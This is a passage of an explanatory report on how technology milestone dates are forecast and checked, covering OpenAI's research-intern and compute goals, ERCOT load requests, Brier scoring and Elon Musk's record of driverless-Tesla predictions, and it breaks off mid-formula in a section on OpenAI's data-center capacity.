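# Forecasts of AI-related technical milestones, and whether compute demand is shortening them

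## How dates for technical milestones are set and checked

Technology forecasting means estimating when a new machine, facility or capability will exist. Executives and analysts publicly name years for the driverless car, the fusion plant, the data center in orbit, the useful quantum computer, or AI that matches human abilities, and investors, suppliers and governments act on those dates. Since about 2024 many forecasters have moved their dates closer, often citing demand for computing power for AI. Testing that explanation takes some care, because forecasters set dates in quite different ways and seldom say which way they used.

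Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes an October 2025 livestream in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached the first goal. The announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), defines an "intern" as a system that can do clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

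OpenAI announced that the prediction had come true. It reported that by mid-August its research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and that over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention in the previous six months. The second figure does not refute the claim, since human interns need steering too. But outsiders have no way to check the claim, even if they find it credible, because OpenAI wrote the definition and built the AI classifier that judged success. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's achievement as one "according to its own metrics".

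### Milestones, targets, forecasts and compute

A milestone is a technical event specific enough that outsiders could agree whether it has happened. OpenAI's AI research intern falls somewhat short of that. A target is a date an organization aims for, which need not be the date it thinks most likely. A forecast states when someone expects an event, ideally with a probability. Altman's remark could be read as either. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* described the intern as something OpenAI was "aiming" to build, which is a target. "Plausible" sounds more like a forecast, but someone could use the word whether they put the chance at 30% or 80%.

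Compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, is measured in chips, in the arithmetic operations they perform, or in the electricity they draw. Data center developers now usually give size as maximum power draw in gigawatts (GW); one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A gigawatt figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the capacity is announced, contracted, under construction or operating. In January 2025, OpenAI committed to securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reported that the company had already passed that milestone. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reported that the company had signed contracts for 10 GW. For comparison, nearly 6 GW came online in all of 2025, a record year, according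 to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

Compute demand is what AI developers and their customers would buy at current prices, whether or not anyone can supply it. When supply is short, sales understate demand, and observers have to infer it from prices and from buyers who were turned away. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out computing capacity, told investors in late 2026 that it could do so "several times over". He added, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*, that H100s, an older generation of Nvidia chip, now rent for more than they did when new. Musk is a seller and may be exaggerating the number of customers, but rising rents on aging hardware are harder to explain without a shortage. Estimates of future demand have also risen quickly. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, said in Asianet Newsable's *AMD CEO Lisa Su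 Sees AI Inference Boom Fueling $1.5T Demand* that her company had raised its 2030 forecast for the central processor market three times in nine months.

### Four ways to arrive at a date

Some forecasters set dates by extending a trend. The computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI figures compiled in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. At that pace, a training run a hundred times larger than today's is ln 100 / ln 5, or about 2.9 years, away. Epoch AI also attributes the growth since 2018 to more chips per cluster (1.7 times a year), longer runs (1.5 times) and faster chips (1.4 times). Multiplied together, these give growth of only about 3.6 times a year, and the same hundredfold increase then takes a little over three and a half years. Two defensible readings of the same record thus give dates some nine months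 apart, and neither accounts for whether enough electricity will be available. Models that turn compute growth into a date for human-level AI must also assume how much compute such a system requires.

Builders set a completion date by adding up the time each step should take. In March 2025 the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius in four months, using prefabricated parts. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, followed the site by satellite for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data center forecasts. Late deliveries from a few suppliers extended the schedule to six months. The shell went up very quickly, but the mechanical and electrical work took far longer, and crews were still installing chillers on the roof in mid-December. SemiAnalysis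 estimates that the 50 megawatts took ten or eleven months, which is still very fast for the industry. Schedules tend to run late rather than early because a late step delays everything that depends on it, while an early one may gain nothing if the next crew or shipment still comes on its original date.

A contract can also supply the date. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) and AMD announced that OpenAI would deploy 6 GW of AMD's chips, with the first 1 GW deployment "set to begin in the second half of 2026". ServeTheHome's *AMD and OpenAI Ink Megadeal for 6GW of Future AI Compute* instead reported that the first gigawatt "will be deployed" in that half-year, which is much harder. In July 2026 AMD still said only that OpenAI would begin bringing systems online before the end of the year and speed up through 2027. Production shipments started in September, and AMD's CEO, Lisa Su, has since said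 that the first systems have reached OpenAI. These deliveries almost meet the milestone as the companies worded it, but ServeTheHome's wording requires a full gigawatt to be in place by December 31.

When there is no trend, schedule or contract to base a date on, people use judgment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that human-level AI "could come as early as 2026". Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, compared this with a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which over three-quarters of respondents agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce human-level AI. Both are opinions of informed people at one moment, and neither comes with a procedure that someone else could repeat and correct. Amodei also gave only the earliest date in a range, so a later arrival could not prove him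 wrong.

### What customers want, what companies announce, and what exists

Press coverage often conflates the date by which customers want a data center, the date its developer announces, and the date it starts up.

In Texas the gap between the first date and the last is enormous. The state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), keeps a list of large electricity users that have asked to connect, most of them data centers. When the list stood at a little over 200 GW, most applicants were hoping to start by the second quarter of 2028, according to Henry, in *Large Load Update*. By April 2026 it had reached 445.8 GW. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* breaks that total down by how far the applicants had come:

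| Stage of request, April 2026 | GW |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 |
| Technical requirements met | 22 |
| Approved to switch on, not yet running | 3.2 |
| Running | 5.9 |

ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gives a preliminary forecast in which peak load on the Texas grid reaches 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032. The highest demand ever recorded on that grid is about 85 GW. The forecast is this high because ERCOT, the grid operator, builds it largely from what customers tell their utilities. About 1.3% of the capacity that customers had requested was drawing power. ERCOT described the forecast as "not a prediction of what will be built".

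Announced dates vary just as much in seriousness. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a planned 5 GW campus in Texas, with 300 MW due in 2026. The developer's website has little on it beyond a contact button, and satellite images show no construction at the site. The research firm Sightline Climate counted at least 16 GW of capacity due worldwide in 2026, found only 5 GW of it under construction, and expected 30% to 50% of the year's large data centers to be late, Latitude Media reported. SemiAnalysis replied that most of the "late" capacity should never have been counted for 2026. Its own forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America that year had moved by about 1% in six months. SemiAnalysis sells that forecast and has an incentive to criticize a rival's, but the two findings are compatible, because an industry can miss a third of its announced dates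 and still build more than ever if it announces enough. Sightline's own analyst told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat 2025's record.

### Slip, remaining time and the Brier score

The crudest check on a date is its slip, the time between the date first given for a milestone and the date it was reached, or the latest date given if it has not been reached. The cloud company Oracle has a campus in New Mexico that was publicly scheduled to start operating in the fourth quarter of 2026. In June 2026 Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, a slip of some months. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who read the permit and pipeline filings, expect first power in 2029, a slip of two years or more. Until a project is running, its slip depends on whose latest date one believes. Slip can also be negative, as with OpenAI's 10 GW milestone, which came roughly three years early if signing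 for the capacity counts as reaching it.

For a forecaster who has given several dates over the years, remaining time is more revealing. Let T(t) be the date predicted at time t. The remaining time is then

H(t) = T(t) − t.

If the predicted date never moves, H falls by one year per year. If the date recedes by a year every year, H stays flat, and the series is a rolling deadline. If the timeline is truly shortening, T itself moves closer and H falls faster than the calendar. Three invented series, each starting eight years out, show the difference:

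| Prediction made in | On schedule: date (H) | Rolling deadline: date (H) | Shortening: date (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2030 (8) | 2030 (8) | 2030 (8) |
| 2024 | 2030 (6) | 2032 (8) | 2029 (5) |
| 2026 | 2030 (4) | 2034 (8) | 2028 (2) |

A project can also get closer to completion while its forecast date slips. If the date recedes by s years each year, with s less than 1, the remaining wait H shrinks by 1 − s years each year, and a wait that began as H₀ lasts H₀/(1 − s) years. For example, a machine forecast to be eight years away takes sixteen years to arrive if its date slips by six months every year. Testing for any of these patterns requires a long series of forecasts by one person about one milestone. Musk's predictions of driverless Teslas, which go back to 2013, are among the few such series. The definition of the milestone must also stay the same, because a forecaster who quietly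 loosens it makes H fall even if nothing has sped up.

Neither measure takes account of how confident the forecaster was. The standard tool for that comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was looking for a way to grade weather forecasters that would not tempt them to play the system by forecasting something other than what they believed. His score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcomes:

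P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, fᵢⱼ is the probability that forecast i gave to outcome j, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect. The worst possible score is 2, for complete certainty about something that fails to happen. (Many later users count only one of the two outcomes in a yes-or-no question, which halves every score.)

Suppose four milestones are due by the end of a year and two of them happen. An executive who gave all four a 100% chance gets a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0 on each success and (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2 on each failure, for an average of 1.0. An analyst who gave 70% to the two that happened and 30% to the two that did not scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 on each. Someone who gave all four a 50% chance would score 0.5, better than the executive. Brier's own example was ten rain forecasts that scored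 0.19, in a period when it rained three times out of ten. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and states f, the expected score is 2[(f − p)² + p(1 − p)], and lower scores are better. The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when f equals p. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". The score is hard to apply to technology executives because they rarely give a probability, and a word like "plausible" can't be scored.

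### How demand could move a date

Demand for compute could bring a milestone forward in four ways, most obviously by bringing in money. OpenAI describes a "flywheel" in which more compute produces better models, better models attract more use, and the revenue pays for more compute.

Large early orders are another channel, because they let a supplier commit to production and put the buyer at the front of the line. AMD sent its first new systems to a few very large customers, and OpenAI's engineers had been working on the systems for months before any deployment.

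When equipment is scarce, buyers look for substitutes. The developers of the New Mexico campus had planned to use gas turbines, but they had trouble with air-pollution permits, and manufacturers were taking years to deliver the turbines. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and applied to use fuel cells instead, which have far lower emissions. A boom like this one can therefore finance technologies that would otherwise have taken longer to find customers.

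The last channel is research itself. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. Researchers were also using Codex, the company's coding agent, more heavily, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown significantly too, so the two possible causes are hard to separate. Better evidence that computing power limits research came from a safety restriction. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power allotted to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2% in a week, and researchers moved enough work onto other models to fill about 85% of the gap.

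Demand for AI computing can also delay milestones. Memory chip makers cannot supply everyone, and Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Surges After Hours As Q3 Sales Surge 45%* lists memory shortages and rising component prices among the factors holding back personal computer sales. Anyone who needs the same parts for a robot or a quantum computer pays the higher prices too. Mark Souza, Microsoft's chief technology officer for Asia, expects a backlog in AI infrastructure "for several years", and Wong Wai Meng of the data center operator Keppel pointed out, in The Business Times' *AI is moving faster than the infrastructure powering it, panellists say*, that energy systems take decades to build. In Realtid's *Vd:ar pekar ut en möjlig flaskhals i AI-boomen*, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, suggests that financing could become a tighter constraint than chips, memory or electricity, because higher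 interest rates make it more expensive to borrow for projects that pay off years later.

Whether money can speed up a project depends on which step is delaying it. Money can pay for a second shift or a different generator. At the New Mexico campus, it could do little about the gas pipeline, because the state land office refused a route across its land and federal regulators then opened a full review. The fuel cells need the gas as much as the turbines did.

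### Why executives' dates may lean early

People can set dates too early without being dishonest. Psychologists use the term planning fallacy for people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take, even when they know how long the last ones took. Japanese students in one study expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they usually finished such work. The essay *Planning Fallacy*, which describes the study, also reports that experienced outsiders who know fewer of the details are often much more accurate than the planners. According to *Planning for the planning fallacy*, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo explained this by saying that planners take an inside view, working through the particular project and imagining it going to plan, instead of an outside view, which is based on how long similar projects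 usually take.

Companies, unlike the students, have investors. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that businesses have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off", and a close date helps to justify the next round of investment. It also helps with hiring, since ambitious engineers would rather join a company that expects to reach the milestone soon.

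Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research program at Cambridge, offered Barfield a kinder explanation. People who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work at the companies betting on them. If he is right, executives mostly believe the dates they give, but those dates could still be wrong. A firm that attracts a field's greatest optimists will give earlier dates than the field as a whole, even if everyone at the firm is candid.

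The stronger defense of insiders' dates is that they know more and have money at stake. They see unreleased models and supplier commitments that outsiders have to guess at. In the AMD deal, OpenAI received a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares, and the first portion vests when the first gigawatt is deployed. The warrant is good evidence that both companies expect the deployment to happen, but weaker evidence about the month, because the reward does not depend on the date. The New Mexico pipeline missed the August 15, 2026 date in its signed contract. Musk told investors that SpaceX would have 13 GW of compute by the end of 2027, while ARK Investment Management, which is generally optimistic about Musk's companies, forecast less than 8 GW. Both forecasts can be checked in a little over a year.

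The standard remedy for optimistic schedules is to make planners take the outside view. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes a way to do this called reference-class forecasting. It grew out of research on poor demand forecasts for public works, and the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005. The forecaster picks a class of similar finished projects, collects how late each one was, and uses that distribution to estimate how late the new project will be. If half of the class ran over by at least 40%, a ten-month schedule becomes fourteen months for an even chance of finishing on time, and longer for a better chance. The forecaster disregards the planner's own reasons for expecting better unless there is evidence that such reasons have held up before.

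ERCOT has done something close to this. In 2025 it moved customers' requested start dates back by 180 days, because large users had tended to start that late, and reduced the amounts of power they had requested. These and other adjustments cut its 2031 forecast from 218 to 150 GW. According to S&P Global (2025), a state utility commissioner, Courtney Hjaltman, complained that the published discounts of 48% and 55% did not reproduce ERCOT's totals. In May 2026 ERCOT offered regulators a cleaner version, a "realization rate", which is the share of computing loads expected to switch on by March 1, 2026 that had done so. But it recommended a different option, a forecast called Batch Zero, because the industry had examined its criteria more closely and because it would lead to a transmission plan that the state could act on.

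The choice of reference class is the part of the method most open to argument. Sightline's finding that 26% of the 110 data center projects due in 2025 were late could serve as a base rate, but SemiAnalysis objects that such counts lean toward publicly announced megaprojects by inexperienced developers. An established cloud company could fairly ask for a different comparison, though a newcomer could ask for one too, with less justification. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, list validity and applicability among the questions still open after about two decades of use. A first-of-a-kind project, such as the first full-scale plant or machine of a new design, has no construction record, so the forecaster has to borrow one from something that only resembles it.

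## Driverless Teslas: dated predictions since 2013

In September 2013 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that within three years Teslas should be able to drive 90% of their miles by themselves. He has kept giving dates ever since. On December 3, 2026 he told shareholders he would be "shocked" if Tesla's software did not work everywhere in the world in 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Musk* (2026). Most of his forecasts predate the surge in demand for AI computing, so they show what his predictions were like without it.

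The milestone is not clearly defined, though. Engineers grade driving systems on a scale from SAE, a standards body. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but a person has to watch the road and is responsible for what happens. A Level 4 car needs nobody's attention inside a defined area or set of conditions, and Level 5 removes those limits. Tesla sells car owners a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Its Robotaxi service, which carries paying passengers, operates much like Level 4 in parts of eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida. Musk has used "autonomous" and "full self-driving" for all of these, sometimes in the same speech.

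### Counting the hits and misses

The most complete public list of Musk's statements about driverless Teslas contains 37 dated predictions, counting a statement that makes two separate claims as two predictions. In the tally below, a prediction is met if what he described existed by the end of the period he named, and partly met if something close to it arrived on time without a feature he had specified.

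| Outcome by December 5, 2026 | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Met | 3 |
| Partly met | 3 |
| Missed | 28 |
| Not yet due | 3 |

Two of the three hits concern the Cybercab, a two-seat Tesla with no steering wheel or pedals. In October 2024 Musk expected to have it in production in 2026, and in January 2026 he narrowed that to April. Tesla began production that month, at a rate Musk called "very slow". The third hit concerns a single trip in June 2025, when a Model Y drove about 15 miles from the Texas factory to its buyer's apartment building with nobody aboard. Tesla then put the car back on the supervised software.

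The systems behind the partly met predictions all either needed human supervision or did less than predicted. Musk said in 2014 that a Tesla would be "90-percent capable of autopilot" the next year, and in October 2015 owners got a system for highways. He promised a wide release of self-driving by the end of 2022, and that November Tesla gave every North American buyer a test version that the driver had to supervise. His "unsupervised" paid service in Austin began in June 2025, as promised, but with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car.

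Calculating a Brier score for Musk requires assuming probabilities for his predictions. If every prediction is read as certain and partly met ones count as failures, the 34 that have come due average 1.82, close to the worst possible score of 2. That reading is harsh, since Musk often says "I think" or "probably". But if each prediction is read as 70% likely, the average is still 0.91, much worse than the 0.5 from answering 50% every time. A forecaster who said 10% every time would have scored 0.16, although picking that number takes hindsight.

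In one respect, these scores make the record look worse than it is. About half of the misses are repeated forecasts of the same event, a Tesla that can drive itself anywhere. They reflect one mistaken belief held for a decade, so they are not independent evidence of bad judgment.

The list is also a biased sample. People compiled it because Musk was already known for missing dates, and they had little reason to record his cautious remarks or the minor deadlines Tesla met. Some entries are questionable. In January 2024 Musk said it would probably become obvious that year that other carmakers should license Tesla's software, which is more a remark about rival executives than a forecast about driving. The list therefore can't be used to estimate how often Musk meets his dates overall, and his dates for data centers in orbit and human-level AI have to be judged on separate evidence. It also can't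 show that he is worse than his peers, since nobody keeps a similar list for the head of Ford.

### A wait that stopped shrinking

The time left until each predicted date shows whether the self-driving car was getting any closer, which the hit rate does not. The table lists nine of the predictions, all for the general claim of a car that drives itself without supervision. Where Musk said "this year" or "next year", the table uses December 31 of that year as the deadline.

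| Said in | What he expected | Remaining time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2014 | Fall asleep in the car, wake at the destination, by 2023 | about 9 |
| Dec 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | 2 |
| May 2017 | Sleeping at the wheel | 2 |
| Nov 2018 | Full self-driving as a general solution | 1.1 |
| Jul 2020 | Basic Level 5 functionality | 0.5 |
| Jan 2021 | More reliable than a human driver | 0.9 |
| Jul 2023 | Level 4 or 5 | 0.5 |
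| Apr 2025 | Sleeping in the car in many US cities | 0.7 |
| Dec 2026 | Unsupervised driving that works worldwide | 1.1 |

Musk's longest-range prediction was among his earliest and also the least wrong. Between 2015 and 2018, the predicted wait fell from about two years to about one, which could have looked like progress at the time, but then it stopped shrinking. Since late 2018, the predicted wait has nearly always been between a few months and fifteen months. Much of that variation comes from the time of year, because a promise for "this year" allows eleven months in January and five in July. This rolling deadline was in place well before the AI boom, and the waits did not get noticeably shorter after 2024, when many forecasters in other fields were moving their dates closer.

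Between December 2015 and December 2026, the predicted date moved ten years later, a slip rate of s = 10/11. At that rate, the formula H₀/(1 − s) turns the original two-year wait, H₀, into 22 years, ending in late 2037. This calculation describes how the dates have moved. It is unsuitable as a forecast because it ignores that Tesla now carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel.

Musk's target also changed. In October 2016 he wanted a demonstration drive from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square "without the need for a single touch", including charging. By 2025 the test was whether someone could sleep in the car in many American cities. Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it’s still hands-on* (2026) reported that he said at the December 2026 meeting that Tesla was "very close" to letting people fall asleep and wake up at their destination. He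 had used almost the same words in October 2014.

### The million robotaxis of 2020

In April 2019, at an investor event called Autonomy Day, Musk said he felt "very confident predicting" that Tesla would have autonomous robotaxis the next year, though not everywhere, because some regulators would not yet have approved them. He added that "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road". The figure was somewhat plausible because Tesla did not need to build the cars. Observers took him to mean that a software update would convert Teslas already on the road, whose owners could then rent them out. The table measures the delay for each part of the prediction from the end of 2020, the most generous reading of "next year". Musk also said at the event that the cars would need no driver oversight by the second quarter of 2020. Measuring from that date would add half a year to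 the delay in the second row.

| Part of the prediction | What has happened | Slip (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid robotaxi rides | Began in Austin on June 22, 2025, with a safety monitor | 4.5 |
| No supervisor in the car | Began with a few cars in Austin in January 2026 | 5.1 |
| Owners' cars in the fleet | Tesla expects the first around the second quarter of 2027 | about 6.4 |
| Over a million robotaxis | About 1,500 registered in Texas in November 2026 | 5.9 so far |

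Tesla's move from monitored to unsupervised robotaxis took longer than the January 2026 start date suggests. In December 2025 Musk called unsupervised driving "pretty much solved" and said that the Austin monitors would be gone in about three weeks, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD’s newest model is coming* (2025). The first cars without monitors were only about three weeks late. But when Tesla opened unsupervised service across the Austin area in June 2026, it had roughly 50 vehicles in the city, while Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had more than 250. ARY News' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026) reported that Tesla's customers sometimes waited over half an hour. By late July paying passengers had covered 2.5 million miles in Tesla's robotaxis, only 380,000 of them without a monitor.

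Growth since then has been very fast. By Tesla's count, its cars passed one million unsupervised miles at the start of September, after the company removed monitors from most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area. Texas's register of vehicles authorized for driverless operation listed 42 Teslas when the state opened it to the public in late May, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026), and 1,507 by November 17, against 1,321 for Waymo. Just over half of the Teslas were Cybercabs. Teslarati, which generally covers Tesla favorably, points out in *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) that a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders.

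The service area has grown in the same way. Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026) puts the Austin zone at 690 square miles, up from about 20 at launch. With the smaller zones in the other seven metropolitan areas, the total is about 1,600 square miles, somewhat less than the area of Delaware. Highway driving had not yet begun as of early December.

Tesla's fleet grew from 42 cars to 1,507 in under six months, doubling roughly every five weeks. At that pace Tesla would have a million robotaxis in the autumn of 2027, but the count started near zero, and Tesla has to build each new car or add one from a customer. Its planned Cybercab plant near Berlin, with an eventual capacity of up to a million a year, is due to start production in 2029. Adding customers' cars, as Musk had in mind in 2019, would be faster.

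Three predictions are due by December 31, 2026. The first is Musk's statement in July 2025 that owners would "confidently" be able to add their cars to the fleet in 2026. In November 2026 he wrote that trials "may" start in December, but Teslarati's *Tesla may test customer-owned Robotaxis as early as next month, Musk says* (2026) notes that Tesla's own guidance is still the second quarter of 2027. A small trial would at best partly fulfill the prediction. The second prediction, for millions of fully autonomous Teslas in the second half of 2026, will miss by a factor of about a thousand. The third was for fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the United States, including dozens of major cities. Tesla's service zones are in only eight metropolitan areas, which together have about a tenth of the country's population, and most of those residents live outside the zones.

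### Software, cameras, regulators and chips

Musk and his executives have given several reasons for the delays, most often regulators. In June 2016 he said that complete autonomy was less than two years away but that regulators would take at least another year. Predictions from 2019, 2020, 2025 and 2026 carry similar conditions. Regulators do hold Tesla back in some places, such as California, where it still needs a safety driver in every car. US rules generally require a foot-operated brake pedal. A manufacturer can get an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles, but Tesla did not apply for one. It certified the Cybercab as compliant itself, and the federal road safety agency is auditing that certification.

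But regulation cannot explain most of the missed dates. Texas has had relaxed rules throughout, and Waymo was running a larger driverless fleet in Austin when Tesla had 50 cars there. *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's self-driving program, told analysts in October 2026 that the main obstacles to expansion were still technological, and that they might become mainly regulatory in the first or second quarter of 2027. This is hard to reconcile with a decade of statements that the technology was nearly ready and was waiting on regulatory approval.

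The usual technical explanation is that the cars need one more software version. In late 2025 Musk said that version 14.3 was where "the last big piece of the puzzle finally lands", and then that a model ten times larger would follow in January or February 2026. Version 15, which has about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, reached the robotaxis by September and began reaching customers in late November. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo adds lidar, which maps the surroundings with lasers. Many experts and rivals think cameras are unreliable in poor visibility. In April 2022 Musk said that Tesla had to solve "neural nets and cameras" to a human standard and would do so that year.

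Musk did not mention computing power as a condition in any of his 37 predictions, but the computer in the car turned out to matter. Tesla presented the chip now called Hardware 3 at the 2019 event where Musk predicted a million robotaxis. In April 2026, seven years later, he admitted that cars with it would never drive unsupervised. According to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026), he later explained that Hardware 3 has about one-eighth of the effective memory bandwidth of its successor, although Tesla had planned for a third, and he blamed a bug in a component licensed from another company. If he is right, a software update could never have turned the cars of 2019 into robotaxis, even with regulators' approval.

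The AI boom has mostly made driverless Teslas harder to achieve, through the memory shortage. Musk said in November 2026 that higher memory and storage prices had doubled the cost of Tesla's current car computer, AI4. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Unsupervised FSD future likely to bring Starlink to every model* reports that Tesla has cut the memory planned for an interim upgrade from 32 to 24 gigabytes to save money. The much faster AI5 chip will go into Tesla's humanoid robots instead of its cars, because Musk considers AI4 sufficient for "superhuman driving". Computing power may have helped with training, where Tesla uses a large model to generate realistic driving scenes for the car's software to learn from. Musk has not said that it brought any date forward, and nothing in the record of his dates suggests that it did.

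### Other companies' dates

Others in the industry shared Musk's optimism from 2015 to 2017. Chris Urmson, who then led the Google project that became Waymo, said in a 2015 TED talk that his team was committed to making sure his elder son, who could get a driver's license in four and a half years, would not need one. Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have a fully autonomous car in ride-hailing service in 2021. BMW, working with Intel and the camera company Mobileye, also gave 2021 as the date for its own fully autonomous car. General Motors told investors in November 2017 that it would launch robotaxis in dense cities in 2019.

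None of these predictions came true on time. Waymo came closest, opening driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, about a year after Urmson's date, but the service let hardly anyone do without a driver's license. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, about two and a half years late. It stopped the rides after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year. Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without launching the service.

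The whole industry underestimated in those years how long the last and rarest driving situations would take to solve. Carmakers then abandoned their projects or cut them back, and Waymo expanded one city at a time, but Musk kept the goal of a car that could drive anywhere and set a new date for it about once a year. Waymo now has more than 4,000 driverless vehicles in 15 US markets and gives over 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026). Before the Austin launch, Musk contrasted Waymo's approach with Tesla's "general solution that works anywhere". A year later, his executives attributed delays to regulations that differ "city by city".

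### "Corporate puffery"

In February 2023 Tesla investors sued over these predictions, arguing that Musk had committed securities fraud by misleading them about when the cars would drive themselves. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in September 2024 but left the investors free to try again. The judge accepted Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", which in US securities law means optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. That description fits some of Musk's predictions better than others. In February 2019 he said that before the year ended a Tesla would find its owner in a parking lot and drive all the way to the destination without an intervention, and added, "That is not a question mark."

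Investors seem to care about the dates. In July 2025 Musk said that Tesla's robotaxis would probably be available to half the US population by the end of that year. When he and his executives were more guarded on an earnings call in July 2026, the shares fell 9.8% the next day, cutting Tesla's market value by more than $140 billion, though other news on the call may have contributed. BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) reports that before the fall the shares traded at over 166 times expected earnings, far above other carmakers, on the promise that robotaxis and humanoid robots would one day bring in most of the revenue. In October Elluswamy told analysts that Tesla had "a clear path" to a fleet of millions but gave no date. In December Musk again named a year.

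## Data centers and chip factories

Companies that are short of computing power can pay the builders of data centers and chip plants to finish sooner, so demand should be most likely to bring dates forward here. It has done so, but by less than the announcements suggest. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that its contracts had passed the 10 GW goal for 2029, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. It had added more than 3 GW of those contracts in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW promised by Amazon, about a fifth of the goal.

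### Contracted and operating capacity

OpenAI had also given an earlier target date. In September 2025 it added five sites to Stargate, its $500 billion data center venture with Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank, and expected to secure the full 10 GW by the end of that year, Fortune (2025) reported. It reached the milestone four months after that. Three weeks before the announcement, OpenAI told investors that it had identified over 8 GW, according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Either the company signed contracts for a lot of capacity in April or the two figures measure different things.

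Much less was running. The research group Epoch AI tracks the sites by satellite, and the site figures below come from its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

| OpenAI's capacity | GW |
|---|---|
| Contracted in the United States, April 2026 | over 10 |
| Planned at the seven US Stargate sites, April 2026 | over 9 |
| Operating at those sites, April 2026 | 0.6 |
| Operating at all of OpenAI's suppliers, end of 2025 | 1.9 |

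Even the 0.6 GW is in doubt. All of it is at Abilene, Texas, where Epoch AI estimated in April that four of eight buildings were running. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reported in June, citing a press release from the site's builder, Crusoe, that the third and fourth buildings were still not online. Cleanview, which also tracks data centers by satellite, estimates that Abilene was at only about 0.2 GW in March.

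Data center power figures are also hard to compare because some count only IT power, which the chips and servers draw, while others count facility power, which includes cooling, lighting and other overhead. The developer of a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, describes it as 1.4 GW of IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW of facility power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates a 90% chance that OpenAI's yearly figures refer to IT power.

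Those yearly figures are the best guide to when OpenAI will have 10 GW running. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* lists 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and a projected 1.9 GW for 2025, roughly a tripling each year. If the tripling continues, capacity t years after the end of 2025 is

C(t) = 1.9 × 3ᵗ,

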